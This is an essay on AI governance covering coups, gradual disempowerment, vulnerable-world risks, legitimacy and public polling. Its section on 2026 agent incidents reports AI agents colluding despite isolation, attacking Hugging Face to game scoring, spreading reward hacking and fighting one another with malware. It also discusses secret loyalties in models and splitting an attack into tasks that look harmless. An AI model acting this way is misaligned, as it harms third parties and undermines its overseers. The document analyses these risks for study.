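Suppose three parties hold a powerful AI system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse it over some period. If any of them can run it alone, the system is safe only if all three behave, so the chance of abuse is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If two must agree, the chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three must agree, it is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

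Requiring agreement is a drawback when action is urgent. Suppose the holders need the system to stop a fast-moving cyberattack, and each has a 10% chance of being asleep, out of reach or wrongly opposed. The same percentages then appear in reverse order.

| Rule | Chance of abuse | Chance of failing to act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three can act | 27.1% | 0.1% |
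| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two out of three holders to agree protects against both abuse and missed emergencies better than relying on a single holder, which is a strong argument for joint control. Requiring all three to agree protects even better against abuse, but if one emergency is sure to arise in the period, it beats two out of three only when abuse would do more than nine times as much harm as a missed emergency. That might be true of launching a weapon. For an emergency stop, the best rule is usually that any one holder can act, because stopping a system by mistake tends to do less harm than failing to stop it.

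These figures assume that the holders go wrong independently of one another. But real holders may be allies, share an ideology, or rely on the same AI model for advice. Suppose each still has a 10% chance of going wrong, but half of that chance comes from a common cause that affects all three at once. The chance of abuse when all three must agree is then 5%, 50 times as high as before. Adding more holders exposed to the same cause would hardly reduce it.

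The arithmetic also assumes that every abuse is equally bad. But a party that abuses one of many similar systems may meet resistance from the others, which a party with the only such system will not face. Spreading AI widely could therefore make abuse more common but less serious, unless a single abuser can do enormous damage before anyone reacts.

### How a few people could seize a country

Scott Alexander points out that a would-be tyrant today needs the help of soldiers and workers. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

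Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need for help in three ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, which would remain when armies and ministries used them and might spread to new models they helped to build. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to do the work of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers.

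Replacing people with copies of one model also removes the protection of having many people decide separately. Suppose a coup needs 20 army units, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If all 20 run on the same model, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance is close to 90%.

Like Alexander in his Kemalist proposal, Davidson and his co-authors want AI that would refuse to help with a coup. They also say auditors should look for secret loyalties, armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person should command enough military AI to take over. Buying from several suppliers would help only if their models were different, because identical models would fail together.

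Nobody has tried a coup of this kind, so the argument that one could happen rests on reasoning about what AI will be able to do. People have never reliably stopped coups by refusing to take part, since plenty have succeeded with human soldiers. But the mechanism is simple and doesn't require AI to disobey anyone. Such a coup may even lead to a takeover by AI, because a leader who seized power with machines would have few people left to check the machines, and would have to trust systems he had just used to break the law.

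The best reason to spread control over AI is that courts, legislatures and rival parties are more likely to notice and resist a plot if their AI is about as good as the government's.

### How everyone could lose control slowly

Institutions also serve people in ordinary times partly because they need people's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this work gives people more influence than voting and consumer choice do, but that its influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human work.

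In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms therefore have to hire people and sell to them. Once AI can do most jobs, a firm that insists on human supervision will lose business to one that doesn't. Firms can copy an AI worker in moments, while a human expert takes years to train and comes with payroll taxes and safety rules. People will also stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, which makes it harder to keep people in those jobs. Everyone might still grow richer for a while, but they would have less and less say over what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

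Culture depends on people too. Kulveit and his co-authors describe ideas as spreading from host to host, and until now the hosts have been human. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful it can become. AI systems can write, choose and pass on ideas, so this limit may disappear. An early, mostly harmless example of something spreading between AI systems is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

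Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have often given them schools and votes in return. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite instead. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would need its citizens even less. It could still hold elections while its AI systems drafted laws, advised ministers and broke up protests before they grew.

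These systems may fail to correct one another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for money at a time when the state no longer depended on them. AI companies, meanwhile, could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. Aligning each AI system with its owner would not prevent any of this. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes, among other measures, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

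### Who would be left with power

Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on coups, doubts that such a process would disempower everybody. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he points out that people would still own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. Consumers with money would still decide which films and ideas succeed. He also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power without noticing, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

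Ownership may protect people less than he expects, because it depends on a state willing to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a living, but once nobody needs human labour, a single confiscation could leave them with nothing. Owning something is also different from controlling it. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, yet he has no say in how the government spends them. The example is imperfect, because British kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Charles I was executed in 1649 after a civil war, and Parliament drove out James II in 1688.

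Leaders who saw the danger might also fail to stop it. They would have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and some might accept a century of wealth and power even if their machines took over afterwards. In Davidson's best version of the scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and customers prefer AIs that flatter them to AIs that warn them. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

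Even if his main objection is right about who would end up with power, most people would still lose theirs. A worker with no property would have little influence in a world run by machines, and not much more in one run by the machines' owners. Competition that nobody directs could therefore lead to rule by a few, even if nobody plots a coup.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who organise, strike, vote and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decide not to go through. Jedlička doesn't expect the resistance to be peaceful. People who expect to be replaced by AI might cause an upheaval before AI can replace them, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money.

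The bills in Congress and the employees' letter of July 2026 support Jedlička's objection, because they show people reacting to AI well before it has displaced them. But resistance needs leverage, which strikers and mutinous troops have because their employers and generals need them. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, people will have less leverage every year, so the objection is more a reason to act early than a reason to relax. Davidson is probably too optimistic in thinking there will be time to respond as problems appear.

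### When one person can do vast damage

Having no controller is most dangerous if a single person can cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

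Bostrom illustrates this with the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and as far as anyone knows only states have had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret, and students would eventually have worked it out for themselves. No government could have confiscated all the glass. Sooner or later people would have started destroying cities, some for ransom and some out of curiosity.

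Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups before they act, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

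A rough calculation shows why it matters how hard a weapon is to make. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon, which is 800 people in a world of eight billion. If one person in a million can make it, and those 800 are no more skilled than anyone else, the chance that anybody is both willing and able is less than 0.1%. If one person in a hundred can make it, there will be about eight such people. AI could cause this change by supplying the skill that most would-be killers lack, even without inventing a new weapon.

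Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. People can also close a vulnerability by inventing an affordable defence, as Vitalik Buterin hopes to do with d/acc. But some attacks may have no good defence, and others may come before anyone has developed one.

The general remedy Bostrom describes would require constant surveillance of everyone, to catch people before they act, and a much stronger form of world government. Whoever ran such a system would have the powers a tyrant needs. Bostrom's argument strongly supports limiting who can use the most destructive technologies, but the argument about coups is an equally strong reason to worry about who would enforce those limits.

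### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a test of hacking skill. It meant them to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them managed to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks, and they were still trying to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

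The group had no leader at first but soon acquired one. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, a newcomer arrived and began to organise projects involving hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the board's founder, whose computing budget was running low, handed over its work to this newcomer, which had more resources. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

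This should trouble people who want many AIs to check one another. The agents had ample opportunity to restrain each other but instead cooperated against their instructions. At least one judged the attack malicious and did not take part, but Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop it (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

The incident can't show how often agents would do this in normal use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. According to Anderson, OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined were not a typical sample. The three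 outside researchers who investigated the incident spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to rely on AI systems, which were often unreliable, to read most of them. OpenAI could also redact what the researchers published.

Experiments can separate a group's influence on its members from the members' own character. Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments, with 20,111 agents and six models, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly.

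Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read their teammates' work and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when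 the earlier cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

These results affect the three-holder calculation. If three agents each had a 7% chance of approving something they shouldn't, and decided independently, all three would approve it about 0.03% of the time. If the second and third could see an earlier approval and copied it 94% of the time, all three would approve it about 6% of the time (0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94), so having three agents would be only slightly safer than having one. The comparison is rough, because cheating on a programming problem is different from approving an abuse of power.

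Some results were encouraging. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures may not apply to mixed groups doing other kinds of work. But they suggest that testing agents one at a time can miss what they will do together.

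Anderson draws the same lesson from a case in which people were in charge, a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers used Claude to break an espionage operation into tasks that looked harmless, then gave each task to a separate Claude agent. Each agent could behave acceptably by its own standards while the group carried out an attack.

Groups of AIs can also fail by fighting. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents shared a body of code but had instructions to translate it into different programming languages. They often tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware. Nobody had told them to fight, and they fought over trivial goals. A society of AIs with many owners would have far more to disagree about, so it would need ways to settle disputes as well as prevent collusion.

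### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Whether spreading AI makes people safer also depends on whether it helps defenders more than attackers. The best evidence so far comes from software. In April 2026 Anthropic began testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

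Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that Mythos found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, 6,202 of them serious. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and judged more than 90% of those to be real. But when The Next Web reported 1,094 confirmed serious flaws, developers had fixed only 97. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings across 113 projects.

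VulnCheck also doubts that so many of the findings were real, because Anthropic's public ledger lists more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. When Mythos flagged five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, curl's lead developer confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Somebody has to investigate each false alarm, and open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers. VulnCheck says elsewhere that nobody has yet worked out how to check and fix flaws "at machine speed with human processes".

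Companies that control their own code have done much better. Techzine reports that business customers used Claude Security, another Anthropic tool, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to Anthropic, a recent release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic sells these tools and benefits from good news about them. The contrast with open-source software is still plausible, because a company can order its engineers to install a fix, while a volunteer may not have time to read the report.

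Fixing most flaws may not be enough. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its owner fixes 95. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the other five, their chance of finding at least one is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). In the long run defenders have an advantage, because they can examine their own code first and a fix protects everyone who installs it. In the short run, publishing a powerful flaw-finding model would help attackers immediately, but it would help defenders only as fast as they could fix the flaws.

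The figures cover flaws and fixes, not attacks, so they don't show that attackers are winning. They also reveal little about biology, where a defence may take years to develop and nobody can quickly fix the human body's weaknesses. For software, they are a reason to limit access to the best hacking models at first, widening it as repairs catch up. They are also a reason to pay for more people and tools to make the repairs, since a head start does little to help a developer who lacks the means to use it.

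### Limiting use without creating a ruler

The case for spreading control of AI and the case for limiting it are partly about different powers. Spreading control is meant to prevent a dictator whom other people cannot refuse, while limiting it is meant to prevent a lone attacker with a superweapon whom they cannot stop in time. Separating the power to stop a system from the power to use it, as Buterin's pause does, would reduce both dangers. Many parties could inspect AI and block its use, but very few could run the most dangerous systems, and none of them could do so alone.

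Bostrom gives an example from biology. Laboratories order custom DNA, and machines that make it could one day let anyone build a virus at home. Governments could have a few closely watched suppliers make DNA for everybody instead of letting everyone own such a machine. Researchers would still get what they need, and the suppliers would gain little power over anything else. An AI company could similarly offer the public a capable model while keeping its most dangerous biological or hacking abilities for users it had checked. Somebody outside the company would have to be able to challenge its choice of users, or the company could favour its friends.

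Given the evidence on correlated failures, reviewers should use models from different companies, as Anderson recommends for monitoring, and record their decisions before seeing anyone else's. At least some reviewers should be people who judge the case without relying on AI. These steps slow approval, so the system suits decisions such as releasing a new model better than responses to an attack already under way.

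Like Buterin's pause, these limits would stop working once people could run a dangerous model on a laptop. By then, defences would have to improve enough to make such a model much less dangerous.

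## Who has the right to decide

Whoever sets limits on dangerous AI needs the right to set them as well as the power. A burglar who gets into a house has the power to decide what happens to the furniture, but not the right. AI developers' position is less clear. Training a more powerful model is usually legal, but if their own warnings are correct, that model could transform or end the lives of people nobody consulted.

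### Four grounds of legitimacy

Political philosophers have offered four main reasons why a decision can bind people who disagree with it: they consented, they had a vote, the procedure was fair, or the results are good.

John Locke argued in 1689 that people come under political authority only by consent. Few people formally agree to obey their government, so he said that living in a country and using its roads counts as tacit consent. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who can't afford to emigrate has no more consented to his government's rule than a man who wakes up on a ship at sea has consented to the captain's. Tacit consent is even less plausible for superintelligence, because nobody can escape its effects by emigrating.

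A vote can bind people who did not consent, provided everyone affected had an equal say. But it is hard to decide who should get a vote. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote to build superintelligence would leave out nearly everyone it affected.

People often accept a court verdict they think is wrong because the procedure was fair. Both sides were heard, and the judge had no stake in the outcome. A company that rules on the safety of its own product does not meet that standard of fairness, even if it is honest.

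The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that good results can justify authority. On his view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by judging for themselves. Scott Alexander defends handing control to AI on similar grounds. The philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat but still have no right to control the patient's diet. Dario Amodei relies on much the same point when he compares rule by AI to autocracy.

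| Ground | Succession | Publishing a powerful model | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Legitimate only for people who each agree to it | Users consent, but the people they might harm do not | Easy for a delegated vote that each person can take back; a ruler over everyone would need everyone's agreement |
| A vote of those affected | A majority has no right to vote away a minority's lives | One country's voters would be deciding for all, since the model crosses borders | An AI president could qualify, as long as elections continue |
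| Fair procedure | No existing body has the authority to approve it | The publisher usually decides alone | Somebody other than the builder would have to run the tests and hear objections |
| Good results | Could justify even forced replacement, if the successors' lives were good enough | Depends on whether defenders keep up with attackers | Justified once the AI governs better, if anyone can tell |

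Only good results could justify replacing people who refuse. The other three grounds rule it out.

The case for giving outsiders a say in decisions about an AI model grows with what they stand to lose and with how hard the decision would be to reverse. A company that publishes a model good at school mathematics affects strangers about as much as a textbook publisher does, so that decision does not need a referendum.

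### Choices nobody can undo

People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result if they might win the next one. A voter with an even chance of losing each vote has about a 0.1% chance of losing ten independent votes in a row, but a 50% chance of losing permanently if a single vote settles everything. Some minorities lose far more than half the time, which is why constitutions protect them. An irrevocable handover of control to AI would turn everyone who voted against it into a permanent minority, along with everyone who later changed their mind.

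John Stuart Mill thought that even consent has limits. He argued in *On Liberty* that a person should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. A population that voted to obey an AI forever would be doing something similar, and would be giving up its children's freedom as well as its own.

An irreversible choice can still be legitimate, though. People have children and donate kidneys, and few people think these choices are illegitimate. Delaying AI is also irreversible for patients who die waiting for a cure that AI would have found. They have a real complaint against a pause, even though society could resume development later.

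Some people hope to avoid the problem by having an AI work out what people would agree to. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, wherever those wishes converged. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, argued to the podcast host Liron Shapira that this does not take proper account of humanity's consent, but Shapira thought consent was already part of the idea.

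Elmore has the better case. A surgeon may be sure that a patient would agree to an operation if better informed, but if the patient is awake and says no, the surgeon has to stop. Predicting a person's answer is a reasonable substitute only when nobody can ask them. Alexander's Parliament of Angels handles this better. Its AI representatives also vote on a prediction of what their owners would think, but the owners can overrule them.

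### Sutton on control and entitlement

Richard Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, that most people now have little influence, and that humans should not feel entitled to the future.

The first is a standard of consent, which works well for someone deciding whether to have a brain implant. It is much harder to apply to succession, because succession affects everyone and a strict reading would let one person veto it. Individual choices can also become less voluntary as they spread. If employers began to hire only people with implants, each new patient would sign a consent form, but many of them would have wanted a job without an implant, and those jobs would no longer exist.

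The second remark describes something many people feel. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into AI, asked people in 69 countries about decisions in their communities. About 46% felt that their opinion mattered only a little or not at all in the setting they cared about most. But 77% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household. Evidently, at least some people who feel powerless still want a say. People can also have a right without the power to enforce it, just as someone who can't stop a robbery still has a right to their property.

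Sutton asked how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have over the future, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to plan the galaxy's next million years. But people can refuse to be replaced without claiming control over the universe's future, just as tenants can refuse eviction without claiming to own the city. Someone who builds a successor over their objections is also insisting on a particular future, with less regard for those who disagree.

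### What people say they want

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, days after an Anthropic employee who had resigned issued a public warning. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Pausing development was favoured by 48% and continuing by 31%, while 22% didn't know. Trump voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%.

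According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report from Irtafax, the option to pause included the claim that AI was already advanced enough, and the option to continue included the claim that AI had great benefits for humanity. Someone who wanted better AI but feared the next model had no obvious answer. Public First put the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and support for a pause was between 45% and 51% across the six countries.

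Other wordings give different results. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction in an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. It also offered more choices about pace, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that a CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September likewise found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Some of the 48% who chose a pause would probably have preferred a slowdown if Public First had offered one.

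Talking Points Memo is right that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether AI will kill everyone. It is much better evidence of what risks people are willing to accept, and most people want someone other than the companies to supervise AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards even if they slow development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Social Europe published results from a larger study of 24,493 people in 11 countries, which began in 2024, well before the current dispute. Support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in Britain. The question was about AI that writes text and makes images, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would let such an authority oversee a superintelligence.

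*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a late September survey of 1,000 registered American voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The firm defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Of the voters surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it.

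The clearest evidence on whether people would hand control to AI comes from questions about government. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey of 1,103 people, about 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. Half preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Even when the question assumed that AI decides more accurately than people, 66% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. That majority sides with Estlund against Raz. The sample came from an online panel, and two-thirds were under 35, so these figures are not a reliable measure of world opinion.

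The project's earlier surveys look friendlier to AI. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, though only about 34% trusted the companies that make chatbots. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. It also reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions than local representatives. That is far above the later 37% and may be an error, since it matches the figure for trust. In 2019, a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Distrust of politicians may explain much of that preference, because people had to compare AI with politicians, not with deciding for themselves.

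People who work on AI safety seem much more open to handover. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, with still more support inside the companies. The estimate is an impression, not a survey result, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay. It also isn't directly comparable with the 3.7%, since supporting some handover in future is different from wanting an AI to make community decisions now. Even if the true figure were half her estimate, handover would have far more support among the people closest to the technology than it appears to have elsewhere. None of these polls asked whether AI should replace humanity.

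### Nobody voted for this

Obsolete argues that no public ever chose to build machines meant to replace human labour, and that none would if given the chance. It asked Amodei whether any country would vote to allow self-improving AI, in a citizens' assembly or a Brexit-scale referendum. It also quoted his co-founder Jack Clark, who has written that AI which needs vast capital spending is "anti-democratic". Senator Bernie Sanders similarly complained in September that the public had had "virtually no input", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

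One reply is that nobody voted for the industrial revolution either. Most people alive today are glad it happened, and a vote in 1780 might well have stopped it. Very little progress would have happened if everyone it disrupted had needed to approve it first.

But governments did make choices about industry. In 1812, when only a small minority of men could vote, the British Parliament made breaking certain textile machines punishable by death. It did not represent the workers who objected to the machines. Later parliaments, which answered to more voters, limited working hours and legalised trade unions. In the industrial revolution, then, people corrected a change after it had started. That precedent is reassuring about AI only if people keep the ability to correct AI's course, and they could lose that ability if they build a superintelligence.

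Letting AI development proceed without intervention is also a choice. Companies decide to train models, investors pay for them, and governments approve power lines and enforce the companies' property rights. When officials decline to intervene, everyone else has to live with the companies' decisions. A ban would also impose one group's choice on another, so supporters of a ban and supporters of free development both owe other people a justification.

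In Politico's figures, 48% support a pause in AI development and 31% support continuing. If a country required a two-thirds majority for any major decision about AI, neither side would have enough votes, so the outcome would depend on the default. Companies would carry on if development were allowed unless two-thirds voted to stop it, but they would have to stop if building required two-thirds approval. Whoever set the default would therefore decide the matter, even though public opinion would be the same in both cases.

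The present default may look more popular than it is, because people who expect something to happen anyway may not bother to oppose it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that most American adults expected companies to develop superhuman AI eventually, but nearly three-quarters wanted advanced AI to be developed slowly and under heavy regulation.

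### Asking the public about Claude's principles

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans how an AI should behave. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own. Anthropic turned the widely supported rules into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

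The exercise showed that ordinary people can write usable rules for an AI. But most of the rules that divided participants dropped out, so the method was least useful for contested questions, which are the ones a society most needs a fair way to decide. The exercise also included only Americans, though people all over the world use Claude.

Obsolete calls the exercise "dressed up 'market research'", because Anthropic alone decided whether and how to use the answers. That is harsh, since the experiment gave people more say than most product surveys do, but the criticism of its scope is correct. Participants could say how Claude should behave, but not whether Anthropic should build more powerful models, how fast, or who should be able to stop it. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that representative governments might one day have input into the constitution, but that he wouldn't do this yet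 because legislatures are too slow. Their slowness is a problem when new models appear every few months, but it also gives a company that wants to keep control a permanent reason to wait.

A better exercise would start with whether to build, and it would bind the company to the result. Elmore presents a pause as a time when society could hold that discussion. Participants would need to hear from people who disagree with the company, and people outside the United States would need some share in the decision.

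### People who do not exist yet

Most of the people affected by a permanent decision may not have been born yet. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for 10,000 years, 1.3 trillion more people would be born, roughly 160 for every person now alive. They cannot vote, and nobody can ask them what they want.

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Few countries have wanted to rewrite their constitution that often, but his principle is a good objection to handing control to AI irrevocably, which would bind every later generation to a choice made by one. A ban on superintelligence would bind them much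 less, because they could repeal it.

Successionists could reply that the trillions of AIs who might exist also deserve a say, and would presumably vote to be created. But if the votes of beings who don't yet exist counted, anyone could win any argument by proposing to create enough supporters. The rule against counting such votes also has to apply to future humans, who have no right to come into existence. Those who do come to exist, however, can claim that they should inherit a world in which they can still make important decisions.

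AIs that already exist and have interests would have a stronger claim than possible ones, but the public is sceptical. The Lion's *Poll* describes a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% (21% of those aged 18 to 29) said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 29% of 2,052 American adults polled in March 2023 would treat an AI equally even if it felt pain as a human does.

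These attitudes could change. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 survey, found that members of the public who used generative AI more often were more in favour of developing AI with experiences of its own, though this does not show that using AI caused the difference. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, at least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make decisions because they are affected and AI is not, but that reason would not apply to an AI that had something to lose.

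Even so, giving such AIs an ordinary vote would not work. A company could copy a model 200 million times before an election and outnumber the human electorate. It could also train an AI to want whatever the company wants, so neither the AI's vote nor its consent would mean what a person's does. Children cannot vote, but the law protects their interests through guardians and courts. A country that came to believe some AIs could suffer might similarly give them guardians independent of the companies that made them.
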